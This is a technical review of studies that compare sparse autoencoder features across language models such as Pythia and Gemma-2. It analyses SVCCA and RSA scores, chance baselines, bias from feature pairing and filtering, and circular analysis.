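Their results for themed groups are more mixed. RSA scores for month names reached only about 0.25, far below the 0.76 for the Pythia models. Son and colleagues also combined themes two at a time. At layer 10 of both models, "Emotion and Time" had an SVCCA score of 0.62 and "Nature and People" 0.63, compared with averages of 0.13 and 0.17 for randomly paired features. "Country and People", reported for layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, scored 0.03, below the random average of 0.13.

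Son and colleagues suggest that the models are unlikely to have grouped countries and people together during training. This doesn't explain the score very well, because if the two models arranged these features in unrelated ways, the real pairing should score about the same as a shuffled one. A much lower score points to a problem with the calculation or to a few unusual features, and it resembles the isolated 0.03 in the Pythia results. The reported p-value of 0.02 is also puzzling. A result so far below the average should have a p-value close to 1 if the p-value is the share of shuffled pairs that scored at least as high. The 0.02 may instead be the share that scored as low or lower.

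Son and colleagues also looked for features that respond to phrases combining an emotion with a time. Between layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, these features had an SVCCA score of 0.53, compared with a shuffled average of 0.02. The researchers take the results as a sign that early layers represent phrases more strongly than single words, but they tested only this combination and call the findings preliminary.

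### RSA scores are much lower than SVCCA scores

RSA is well below SVCCA wherever the two studies report both measures for whole layers of different models. In the Gemma-2 comparisons, RSA is less than a third of SVCCA. The gap also appears in the themed groups and is especially wide for countries in the Pythia models, where SVCCA is 0.72 and RSA is 0.10.

The two numbers are on different scales, but an RSA score of 0.195 is low in itself. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common, which here is about 4%. The ranking of distances between features in Gemma-2-2B is therefore very little help in predicting their ranking in Gemma-2-9B. The average for shuffled pairs is 0.0004, so the agreement is weak but clearly different from zero. Lan and colleagues also describe the RSA results as showing weaker similarity.

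Part of the gap may come from SVCCA's tolerance of uneven stretching, and part from the many nearly perpendicular pairs that dominate the RSA ranking. A score near 0.2 could therefore reflect strong agreement among a few related features and almost none among the rest, or weak agreement throughout the dictionary. A single score for a whole layer cannot distinguish these possibilities, which have different implications for how features are organised.

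RSA is a more direct test of random organisation, but the high SVCCA scores would also be surprising if the directions were random, unless the pairing produced those scores.

### What the authors claim

Lan and colleagues conclude that parts of the feature spaces are highly similar across models, especially in the middle layers. They describe the features as "weakly universal" and do not claim that different SAEs consistently find the same ones. They say that many parts of the feature spaces do not match, which could be due either to the models or to the limitations of SAEs. Their controls, which include SAEs trained on a Pythia model with random weights and SAEs trained from different seeds, affect how strongly the scores support their conclusion.

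They also acknowledge that they tested only similar models, using SAEs of the same or similar size. They do not present the results as a test of random organisation, which would also require arguing that random arrangements would not have produced the same scores.

Son and colleagues go further and describe universality as a structural property of the Gemma family. They say that practitioners could develop interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them "unchanged" on the 9B model, but their scores don't support this. SVCCA and RSA ignore rotation, so a high score doesn't mean that a direction from one model would work in the other, and the two models have different numbers of dimensions. A tool that relies on particular directions would need some way of translating them between the models, and it might also rely on features that have no counterpart in the other model.

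### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, only these two studies appear to have reported SVCCA or RSA scores for paired SAE features from different language models. More recent work has used other measures.

Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, proposed extending the comparison to models each trained on a different language. Such models would be more independent than two English-language models trained on similar text. They planned to use Goldfish, a collection of small models covering 350 languages, and to train an SAE on every layer. Because the models do not share a vocabulary, they would pair features by how strongly they responded to translations of the same sentences. The proposal contains no results, and its main score is the average correlation between the activations of paired features, which does not depend on the features' directions.

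The follow-up study, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), compared the models' activations on translated sentences without using SAEs. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares the similarities among items in one space with those in another. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average last-layer score was 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 after shuffling. For five larger models from different research groups, each trained on a single language, the averages were 0.71 and 0.18.

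Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation from each model's space to another's. After rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. They also took the English model's activation for a country, rotated it and inserted it into the German model in place of the activation for a different country. This made the inserted country's capital a more likely answer in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random vectors.

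This is good evidence that separately trained models have similar activation spaces, and it avoids the problem of pairing features because each sentence is paired with its translation. But it does not rule out random organisation. An activation vector is roughly a sum of the decoder directions of its active features. If those directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between two sentences depends mainly on which active features they share and how strongly those features fire. Two models with the same features could therefore have similar patterns of sentence similarity even if the feature directions in each were random. Fitting a rotation doesn't solve this, because any two sets of vectors with matching inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection.

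Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single SAE on four models from different families: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Because the models use different tokenizers, the researchers cut the text into stretches that began and ended at the same places in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 5, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in every model. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Its features' activation correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as those of separately trained SAEs whose features were matched afterwards.

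Some of that correlation comes from the training, which rewards the SAE for using one model's features to reconstruct another's activations. Even so, the result suggests that earlier studies may have found a low share of matching features partly because the SAEs were trained separately, and not only because the models differ. Each shared feature has a decoder direction in all four models, so researchers could compare the cosines between directions across the models without first matching features. The main results of Ognev and colleagues cover when the features fire, what they mean and what effects they have, but not whether their directions have the same relative geometry in each model.

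## What would unrelated dictionaries score?

The scores for the two Gemma-2 models, 0.70 for SVCCA and 0.195 for RSA, are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated dictionaries would score. For RSA, that chance level is 0. For canonical correlation, which SVCCA uses, it can be anywhere from almost 0 to 1, depending on the number of features and components. The shuffled scores that Lan and colleagues published are so low that their SVCCA probably compares the dictionaries along only one axis, which would make the 0.70 much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

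### Chance levels for the two measures

Shuffling the pairing moves each distance in model B's table to a random place. Over all possible shuffles, every place in the table gets the same average rank, so RSA's chance level, the average correlation with model A's table, is exactly 0. Individual shuffles give correlations slightly above or below 0, and closer to it when there are more features. The published averages match this, at 0.0004 for whole layers of the Gemma models and 0.00 for every themed group in the Pythia models.

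Canonical correlation behaves differently because it uses the combinations that match best. The more combinations there are, the better the best match will be by chance. Its average over many shuffles also stays above 0, since flipping an axis turns a negative correlation into a positive one.

A formula from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, makes the chance level easy to work out. Suppose that the first stage of SVCCA reduces each dictionary to k components. Each component is a list of n numbers, one for each feature, and the lists can be scaled to length 1 and made perpendicular to one another. The formula adds up the squared overlaps between every component of X and every component of Y, then divides by k. There are k² such overlaps. If the dictionaries are unrelated, each squared overlap averages 1/n, for the same reason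 that the squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. The average squared correlation is therefore:

mean of ρ² = (k² × 1/n)/k = k/n

(The method also subtracts the average from each list, which changes n to n − 1, but this hardly matters here.) With 100 components (k) and 1,000 features (n), unrelated dictionaries would have an average squared correlation of 0.1. SVCCA averages the correlations instead of their squares, so its chance level is higher, between k/n and √(k/n), which is between 0.1 and 0.32 in this example.

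The measure is uninformative once there are at least as many dimensions as features. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by linear stretching then gives the same result whatever the data. In the Pythia comparison, each of the 24 emotion features has a direction with at least 512 coordinates, so some weighted combination of coordinates will reproduce any list of 24 positions exactly. A combination from model A can therefore match whatever positions the features have in model B, and every canonical correlation is 1 however the features are paired.

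SVCCA drops minor components, but this doesn't solve the problem unless it drops most of them. After centring, 24 features span 23 dimensions. If SVCCA kept 20 components for each model, the two sets would overlap in at least 17 dimensions, because 20 + 20 − 23 = 17. At least 17 of the 20 correlations would then be exactly 1, and the score would be at least 0.85. Yet Lan and colleagues report an average of 0.15 for shuffled emotion features.

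### What the two published tests rule out

Lan and colleagues compare each themed group with two baselines. One is the shuffled-pair baseline, following a procedure Kriegeskorte and colleagues used for RSA. The other takes a random set of features of the same size from each model and pairs features between the two sets by activation correlation.

A strength of the shuffled-pair test is that it keeps both learned dictionaries, including any clusters or dominant axes in each. Two dictionaries therefore can't beat the baseline just because both have this kind of structure. They beat it only if features that fire together also have corresponding positions. Lan and colleagues similarly describe the result as showing that comparing two groups of features is not enough and that the features must be paired.

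The test rejects the hypothesis that the pairing carries no information about the directions, which does not quite rule out random dictionaries. If both dictionaries were random and their features were paired by a method independent of their directions, the real pairing would be equivalent to another shuffle and would pass the test only 5% of the time. But Lan and colleagues pair features by their activations, which depend on the SAE's weights, so two random dictionaries paired this way might also beat their own shuffles. The baseline can't show whether they would, because it starts from learned dictionaries and scrambles them only after the pairing step has chosen which features to keep.

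Every themed group passed the random-subset test, but this adds less evidence than it appears to, because in practice the test nearly repeats the shuffled-pair test with different features. If 24 features are drawn at random from each of two dictionaries of 32,768, the two draws will contain only 24 × 24/32,768, or about 0.02, matching pairs on average, even if every feature has a perfect counterpart in the other model. For draws of 228, the size of the time group, the average is 1.6 pairs. Nearly every feature in a random subset is therefore paired with one that represents something else. Passing the test is evidence against the idea that any two sets of this size would score as highly, but that idea was already unlikely.

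### The shuffled scores fit a single component

Lan and colleagues describe their SVCCA score as an average over the most informative components but don't state how many they keep. Raghu and colleagues keep enough to explain 99% of the variation, while *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten. The published shuffled scores make it possible to infer how many Lan and colleagues kept.

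Suppose SVCCA keeps one component for each dictionary. Every feature then has a single position along one axis in each model, and the score is the correlation between two lists of n positions, with any minus sign removed. For unrelated lists, the correlation follows roughly a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is:

√(2/(πn)), or about 0.80/√n

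A similar calculation with two components per dictionary gives about 1.15/√n. With ten components, it gives about 2.7/√n when n is large. The table compares the first two predictions with the shuffled averages that Lan and colleagues report for their themed groups in the Pythia and Gemma models.

| Group | Features | Reported average | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, Pythia | 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
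| Time, Gemma | 228 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Calendar, Pythia | 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Calendar, Gemma | 105 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Nature, Gemma | 51 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Nature, Pythia | 46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| People and roles, Gemma | 36 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Emotions, Gemma | 35 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Countries, Pythia | 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| People and roles, Pythia | 31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
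| Emotions, Pythia | 24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Countries, Gemma | 21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The one-component prediction is within 0.02 of the reported average in all twelve rows, and the two-component prediction is too high in all of them. Ten components would give about 0.18 for the 228 time features, more than three times the reported value.

Results for whole layers also suggest that SVCCA kept a single component. For Gemma-1-2B and its instruct version, about half of the 16,384 features survived the filters. With one component, the expected shuffled average for that many pairs is 0.009, and the reported figure is 0.008. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the expected average is about 0.014 if the typical 20% of pairs survived, and the reported figure is 0.009. That fit is looser, but the reported average comes from only ten shuffles. If SVCCA had kept nearly all the components, it would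 have scored close to 1 for any pairing of these two models' features, because Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions and only about 3,300 pairs would be left to compare. Son and colleagues found shuffled averages between 0.005 and 0.034 for the same two models, which is also consistent with a single component and far too low for hundreds.

The averages alone don't rule out that the calculation matched ten axes one by one, without searching for the best combinations, and averaged the sizes of the ten correlations. That would give the same shuffled average as a single axis, but the scores would vary less from shuffle to shuffle. The p-values give some idea of how much they varied. The 21 country features in the Gemma models scored 0.39, more than twice their shuffled average, yet the p-value was 0.07. That is close to the p-value of 0.08 for a single correlation of 0.39 among 21 unrelated items,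 whereas an average of ten would almost never reach 0.39 by chance. The match is rougher for the 51 nature features, which scored 0.30 with a reported p-value of 0.01, where a single correlation would give 0.03.

All of this is inferred from published tables. Checking the number of components in the code Lan and colleagues released, in the univ_feat_geom repository, would settle it. Until someone does, the single-component reading is the best explanation of the numbers, and it would also explain two odd results.

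One is the SVCCA score of 0.03 between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, which rose to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues removed pairs with shared partners. With the 7,788 pairs they had before that step, an average over nearly all the components would be at least 0.10 even if the pairing were random, so 0.03 would be below chance. A single correlation can easily be 0.03, and removing some pairs can make it jump because a different axis may become the largest in one of the dictionaries.

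The other is Son and colleagues' score of 0.03 for "Country and People", well below its shuffled average of 0.13. That average suggests a group of about 38 features, and a single correlation between 38 unrelated pairs would be 0.03 or smaller about 15% of the time. The low score could therefore be due to chance, but its reported p-value of 0.02 still needs a special explanation, such as an error in the calculation.

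### What one shared axis could explain

If SVCCA used one component, the 0.70 for the Gemma-2 models means that paired features have similar positions along the largest axis of each dictionary. It doesn't show whether they agree along any of the other axes, of which Gemma-2-2B has more than 2,000, so it wouldn't support the natural reading of an SVCCA score, that two spaces match in most of their directions.

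A shared axis would also help to explain why RSA is so much lower. Suppose one axis carries 1.5% of the variation among the directions in each dictionary, the positions of paired features along it have a correlation of 0.70, and the dictionaries are otherwise random and unrelated. The axis then adds a component with a standard deviation of 0.015 to each cosine. Everything else adds a random component, with a standard deviation of about 0.021 in the smaller model and 0.016 in the larger one. The axis therefore accounts for about 35% of the variance of the cosines in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one, or roughly 40% overall. Each cosine depends on the positions of two features, so the 0.70 enters twice, and the correlation between the two sets of cosines is about 0.70² × 0.40, or 0.2. Lan and colleagues reported an RSA score of 0.195.

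This calculation shows that a single shared axis, carrying less than 2% of the variation, would be enough to produce both published scores. The Gemma models could still share more than one axis. The calculation uses ordinary correlation instead of ranks and leaves out the clusters found in real dictionaries.

Neither study reports what the largest axis contains. It may be a common mean direction. If all the decoder directions in a dictionary lean slightly the same way, its largest component may mostly reflect how far each feature leans. The axis could also be frequency, with features for common tokens at one end and features for rare ones at the other. Paired features fire on many of the same tokens, so they usually fire about equally often. If each model sorted its features by frequency, the pairs would line up along that axis even if the finer details of their arrangement didn't match.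 A dictionary with such an axis would not be purely random, but the axis would give little evidence about whether related meanings sit close together.

Kornblith and colleagues compared image-recognition networks trained from different random starting weights and found that their largest components were similar. A one-component SVCCA would measure only this kind of agreement.

In a small themed group, the largest axis may only separate one cluster from the rest. In the Pythia emotion group, the four or five features that respond to "free" could form such a cluster. If they sit close together in both models and away from the other emotion features, this alone could produce a high correlation along one axis. The SVCCA score of 0.83 for emotions would then mostly reflect one word. This would still link position to meaning, but it wouldn't show that the two models arrange emotions in the same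 way.

The RSA scores don't depend on any of this, since RSA has no components to choose. Its high scores for month names and emotions in the Pythia models are therefore better evidence of a shared arrangement than the SVCCA scores in the same study.

### Small p-values and the size of the agreement

Both studies emphasise their small p-values, but a p-value depends on the number of features as well as on how well they agree, and whole layers have thousands of features. A single correlation across n pairs is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 2/√n. With the 4,796 pairs in the main Pythia comparison, a correlation of 0.03 would be significant, even though the two lists would share less than 0.1% of their variation. Almost any slight agreement between two layers would therefore give the p-values of 0.00 to 0.01 that Lan and colleagues report for nearly every pair of layers. They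 ran only 100 shuffles for these comparisons because the shuffled scores varied so little, which is also a result of having so many features.

The themed groups show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the Pythia models, the time and countries groups both have an RSA score of 0.10, but the p-value is 0.00 for the 228 time features and 0.03 for the 32 country features. Sorting the groups by p-value would therefore partly sort them by size.

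Son and colleagues argue that even their weakest SVCCA score, about 0.30, is too strong to be due to chance. They are right, because with around 3,000 pairs the significance threshold would be below 0.04. But they also describe the models as "strongly aligned", which a p-value can't support. If the score is a single correlation, 0.30 means that the positions of paired features along one axis share about 9% of their variation.

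*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) separates the two questions by reporting both a p-value and a score rescaled so that chance agreement is 0. This rescaling would change little for whole layers, because their shuffled averages are already close to 0. It also would not remove any agreement that the pairing step creates.

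## How much agreement can the pairing step create by itself?

Pairing features by their activations can make two random dictionaries look as if they share an arrangement. The size of the effect depends on how many dimensions the decoder directions effectively occupy. For the Gemma-2 models, an idealised calculation gives an RSA score of about 0.01 if the number of dimensions is realistic, and about 0.2, the published level, if it is extremely low. Filtering the pairs and having several features for the same word can raise the scores further.

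### How two random dictionaries can agree

Suppose that models A and B have the same activation space up to rotation, that both dictionaries are random, and that each feature fires when the activation vector extends far along its decoder direction. One feature of model A points towards the region that represents weekdays, so it fires on weekday names. The rotation maps its direction to the same region in model B's space. Model B probably has no feature pointing exactly there, but one of its tens of thousands of random features will be closest. That feature will fire on weekday names more than the others do, so its activations will correlate most strongly with those of model A's feature, and the two will be paired.

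If a second feature of model A happens to lie close to the first, its partner in model B will lie near the rotated copy of the second direction, so the two partners will tend to be close together as well. Features far apart in model A will tend to have partners that are far apart. The paired score will therefore be above both 0 and the shuffled-pair baseline, even though chance alone placed the directions in both dictionaries.

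An SAE with random directions can still pick out recognisable concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping the decoder directions fixed at random values. On Gemma-2-2B, one such SAE explained 57% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. Its accuracy at picking out concepts such as sentiment or programming language with a single feature was 0.69, compared with 0.72. In another version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The resulting features were almost as easy to interpret as those of a fully trained SAE. Recognisable features therefore don't prove that an SAE has learned its directions, although these results don't show that the SAEs in the cross-model comparisons have random ones.

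### The size of the effect

Neither Lan and colleagues nor Son and colleagues estimate how much agreement the pairing alone could produce. The calculation here is a rough, unpublished estimate that assumes ideal conditions.

Let xᵢ be the direction of feature i of model A after rotation into model B's space, and let yᵢ be the direction of its partner. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is c. The partner's direction is then a mixture of the rotated direction and a random direction eᵢ perpendicular to it:

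yᵢ = c xᵢ + √(1 − c²) eᵢ

The cosine between the partners of features i and j is:

yᵢ · yⱼ = c² (xᵢ · xⱼ) + terms containing eᵢ or eⱼ

The extra terms average 0 and are unrelated to xᵢ · xⱼ. Cosines vary equally widely in both dictionaries, so the correlation between the two sets of cosines is c². (RSA uses ranks, which lowers this by about 5%.) A position along a single axis involves only one feature from each dictionary, so the positions of paired features along corresponding axes have a correlation of c, which is the relevant figure if SVCCA keeps only one component.

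The remaining step is to find c, the highest cosine between one direction and n random ones. Korznikov and colleagues use a bound on the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least t with a given direction in d dimensions, which is at most exp(−dt²/2). Multiplying by n gives a limit on the expected number of directions that close, and this limit falls to 1 at:

t = √(2 ln n/d)

For 32,768 features in 512 dimensions, this gives 0.20. The formula slightly overestimates c, which averages 0.18 under the exact distribution. The value of d equals the model's width only if the directions spread evenly over all dimensions. If a few dimensions carry most of the variation, the effective number of dimensions is lower and the best partner is closer. The table shows the size of this effect.

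| Features in each dictionary | Effective dimensions | Cosine with best partner (c) | Expected RSA (c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 512, the width of Pythia-70m | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 16,384 | 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 16,384 | 1,200 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 16,384 | 200 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 16,384 | 70 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

After pairing, two random dictionaries with an effective dimension near 70 would reach the RSA score of 0.195 that Lan and colleagues found for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. If the effective dimension were the full width of the smaller model, they would score close to zero.

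The calculation assumes that the activation spaces match exactly, that features fire along their decoder directions, and that the best-correlated partner is always the nearest one. Real SAEs don't meet any of these assumptions exactly, and most departures from them would make the partners worse and the score lower.

The SVCCA score of 0.70 is harder to reproduce this way. Even with 70 dimensions, c is only 0.45, and the largest axes of two evenly spread random dictionaries would not correspond, because chance would determine them in each dictionary. An uneven spread could give a higher score. If activations vary much more along one axis than along the others, that axis most influences when features fire, so partners will match better along it than they do overall.

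### How many dimensions do the directions occupy?

A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal components, it is:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio (PR) is d if the variation is the same in every dimension and 1 if it all lies along one axis. When directions are unevenly spread, the standard deviation of the cosine between two of them is about 1/√PR, so PR replaces d in the calculation.

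Several measurements of the residual stream give very low participation ratios. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with 768 dimensions and found ratios of roughly ten in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports 33 to 65 for most of the residual stream in larger models, excluding a small part closely tied to the model's prediction. The ratio did not grow with width, and was 36 in Llama 70B and 42.5 in Qwen 72B, which each have 8,192 dimensions. If these figures applied to decoder directions, the pairing step could produce RSA scores with 16,384 random features of 0.2 at a ratio of 70, 0.4 at 33 and about 0.8 at ten.

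However, the participation ratio depends heavily on the largest components. If one component carries 15% of the variance, the ratio can't exceed 45, no matter how evenly the rest is spread. Other measures can give different results. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that an estimate based on principal components grew almost one-to-one with width in the Pythia models, while an estimate that allows for curved surfaces hardly grew.

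A more serious problem is that these figures describe activations, whereas the geometric scores depend on decoder directions. Suppose activations varied in only 70 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, but random decoder directions spread over all of them. Each direction would have about 3% of its squared length in the 70 dimensions that determine when the feature fires. The best partner might have a cosine of 0.45 within that part but would match the rest only by chance, so its overall cosine would be about 0.45 × 0.03, or 0.014, and the expected RSA score would be practically 0. A score of 0.2 requires directions concentrated in the same few dimensions as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues tested this kind of dictionary when they drew the directions of one of their random dictionaries to match the spread of the activations.

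Trained dictionaries seem to be much less concentrated. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) analysed an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The variances of its decoder directions fell off as a power law with a slope of −0.47 across the 100 largest components. Those 100 components alone have a participation ratio of about 70. If the same slope continued through all 2,304 components, the ratio would be about 1,200 and the expected RSA score would be near 0.01. The true ratio depends on the variances of the smaller components, but it would be as low as 70 only if nearly all the variance lay in the first 100.

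The slope also varied by layer. It was only about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24, so the directions were more evenly spread there than in the middle of the model. The pairing step would therefore create slightly more agreement in the middle layers, where both cross-model studies found their highest scores. But the expected RSA scores are about 0.013 in the middle and 0.007 at the ends, a difference far too small to explain the published peak.

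The activation correlations of the paired features are another reason to doubt that random dictionaries produced the published scores. If activations follow a bell curve in every direction and each feature fires on one token in 200, two features with a cosine of 0.45 would have an activation correlation of about 0.08, and two with a cosine of 0.18 would have one of about 0.01. Lan and colleagues discard pairs below 0.1, so they would discard a typical pair from two random dictionaries. In the middle layers that Son and colleagues compared, the average activation correlation was about 0.60 before filtering.

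Under the same assumptions, partners would need a cosine above 0.9 to fire that similarly, and the RSA score would then be above 0.8, but the published scores are around 0.2. Either the two activation spaces match much less closely than the calculation assumes, or features that fire alike often have quite different directions. The second is plausible because activations on text do not follow a smooth bell curve. If a word appears many times, two features can both fire on nearly all of its occurrences even though each is only partly aligned with the word's direction.

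The relation between c and the RSA score holds whether or not the dictionaries are random. An average cosine of 0.44 between partners after rotation would be enough to produce a score of 0.195, whatever the cause of their alignment. The pairing step could contribute to that alignment without being its only source.

### What the filters add

Lan and colleagues typically discard four fifths of the pairs. They require the two features in a pair to share a top token, so the pairs they keep tend to be those whose features fire most alike. If features that fire more alike also correspond better in direction, the kept pairs will also be those whose directions correspond best.

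For two evenly spread random dictionaries, keeping only the fifth of pairs with the highest cosines would raise the expected RSA score only slightly, because most features match their partners about equally well. The score would rise from 0.033 to 0.040 in the Pythia example, and from 0.21 to 0.25 with 70 effective dimensions.

The effect is much larger if good and poor matches are mixed. Suppose a fifth of the features have partners with a cosine of 0.5, and the rest have partners with a cosine of 0. The distance between two features then carries over to model B only if both belong to the matched fifth, as in 4% of all combinations. The score for the whole dictionary would be about 0.25 × 0.04, or 0.01. A filter that removed every poor match would raise it to 0.25. This score would be correct for the remaining features but almost useless for comparing the two full dictionaries.

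Lan and colleagues show how much filtering pairs can affect the score. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on a small one-layer model and got an SVCCA score of 0.73. The score rose to 0.94 after they removed pairs with full stops or padding among their top tokens. It stayed at 0.73 when they instead removed pairs based on seven randomly chosen tokens, so discarding pairs does not automatically raise it. Lan and colleagues suspect that activation correlation matches punctuation features badly. If SVCCA keeps only one component, punctuation features may also have determined the largest axis, and removing them may have made a different axis the largest.

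The scores also influenced the choice of method. Lan and colleagues cite the large improvement in scores as a reason to think punctuation features add noise. They used one-to-one pairs in their main results because this made most scores slightly higher. Both choices are reasonable, but choosing between reasonable methods by their scores makes the final scores too high on average. The bias is probably small for whole layers, where one-to-one pairing usually made little difference. It may be larger for the themed groups, where they describe the one-to-one scores as vastly better.

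Son and colleagues argue that their filter made real matches clearer without artificially boosting the scores. It raised the highest average activation correlation from 0.70 to 0.74, while many correlations in the surrounding layers fell by 0.10 to 0.15. But their argument covers only activation correlation. They do not report SVCCA or RSA scores without the filter, so its effect on those geometric scores is unknown.

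### Several features for one word

An SAE can have several features for the same word, which can raise the RSA scores of small groups. In the emotion group, the 24 features of Pythia-70m cover only 13 words, with up to four features for one word. The counts for Pythia-160m are similar.

Features for the same word probably point in similar directions, since they all help to reconstruct the activations for that word. Suppose each word's features form a tight cluster, and each model places its clusters at random. The 24 features form 276 pairs, of which 19 share a word. Those 19 pairs have the shortest distances in both models, and the other 257 distances are unrelated. If p is the share of pairs with a word in common, the expected score is:

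RSA = 3p(1 − p)

When p = 19/276, this is 0.19. The published score for emotions is 0.46, so repeated words could account for about two fifths of it without any agreement on how different emotions are arranged.

Repeated words explain less of the 0.76 for month names. If the 32 month features were spread evenly over the 12 names, 28 of their 496 pairs would share a month, which would contribute about 0.16 to the score. But if both models separated the same 16 features from the other 16, and every distance within a group was shorter than every distance between groups, p would be 0.48 and the score would be 0.75. Such a division might separate dates from other uses of words like "May" and "March". Lan and colleagues publish word counts only for emotions, so it isn't possible to tell whether the month features divide this way.

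Repeated words barely raise the RSA score for a whole layer. Even if each of the 4,796 features in the main Pythia comparison shared its word with three others, pairs with a shared word would make up 0.06% of all pairs and add about 0.002 to the score.

Clusters of near-duplicate features also make pairing mistakes hard to detect. If two "pain" features swap partners, their distances to all the other features barely change, so a high score for a small group doesn't show that the individual pairs are correct.

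### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call a closely related problem circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines it as using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it, when the result is not independent of the selection, and counts sorting as a form of selection. Pairing features is a kind of sorting, because it decides which rows of the two matrices go together, and the filters are selection in the ordinary sense.

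Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem using brain scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels (small volumes that make up a brain scan) that responded differently under different conditions. They then split the data in half and used activity patterns from one half to identify the object type and the judgement task in the other. Accuracy was above 90% for both, where guessing would give 50%.

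They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers, because the selection had favoured voxels that happened to behave consistently in both halves. When they selected voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. With the real brain data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so double dipping had produced that apparent effect. Accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

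Of 134 brain-imaging studies that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 made this mistake in at least one analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of those studies were wrong, because the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to the claim. Similarly, a flaw in the procedure for comparing SAEs doesn't by itself show that the agreement is false.

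The brain-imaging analogy is inexact because the selection there exploited noise, while the SAE pairing exploits a real correspondence between the activations of two models. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a closer form of circularity, in which researchers inadvertently present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Here, the pairing step has already established that features of the two models fire on the same text. If geometry follows from firing, a high geometric score is partly a second measurement of the same fact.

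A related effect is that a search through thousands of neurons will find some correlation by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* corrects for this with a rotated baseline, but the SVCCA and RSA scores for SAE features have no such correction.

### Does scoring the weights avoid the problem?

The strongest defence of Lan and colleagues' method is that its two steps use different information, pairing features by their activations and scoring them by their decoder weights. If a feature's activations were independent of its decoder direction, the pairing could not bias the score.

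Training makes a feature's decoder direction depend on when the feature fires, because it favours directions that suit the activations on which the feature fires. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that the statistics used for selection and testing must be independent when the effect under study is absent, not merely different. Here they may not be independent, because the calculation above shows that activation correlation can favour pairs with corresponding directions even when the dictionaries are random.

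The test with two SAEs for one small model shows how closely features' activations and directions can be connected. Because both SAEs work in the same activation space, Lan and colleagues could also pair features by the cosine between their directions. This is circular, since it uses geometry both to choose the pairs and to score them. The pairs had an average cosine of 0.9 and an SVCCA score of 0.92. Pairing by activation had given an SVCCA score of 0.94 after filtering. By this measure, pairing features by when they fire aligned the two dictionaries as well as pairing them by direction. The connection may be looser in larger models, where a feature's firing depends on more than a single word.

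Another reply is that activation correlation does not track the geometric scores. The well-correlated pairs with an SVCCA score of only 0.03 are weak evidence for this, because they probably come from the anomalous pair of Pythia layers. More convincingly, some early and late layers have well-correlated pairs but low scores. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any set of pairs with similar activations would score highly.

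They don't rule out the mechanism described here, which requires the two activation spaces to correspond as well as the features to fire similarly. The score also depends on how widely the directions are spread. Two layers could share many features that fire on particular words but differ in most of their activation space. Those features would then have high activation correlations and low geometric scores. The reply therefore shows that pairing alone isn't enough to produce a high score, but pairing may still contribute to the high scores that do occur.

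Lan and colleagues also argue that consistently high scores are possible only if the features are paired correctly. Random pairing mistakes do lower the score. But two random dictionaries still score above 0, even though their features have no true counterparts and so cannot be paired correctly. This happens because the pairing procedure systematically favours the feature nearest to the right place.

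These replies are stronger against the claim that pairing explains all of the agreement. The best estimate of the RSA score for random dictionaries is near 0.01, and real pairs fire much more alike than random ones would. Most of the published score of 0.195 therefore probably comes from something other than pairing. It could still come from a correspondence between the models' activations, if each SAE learned directions that follow its own model's activations.

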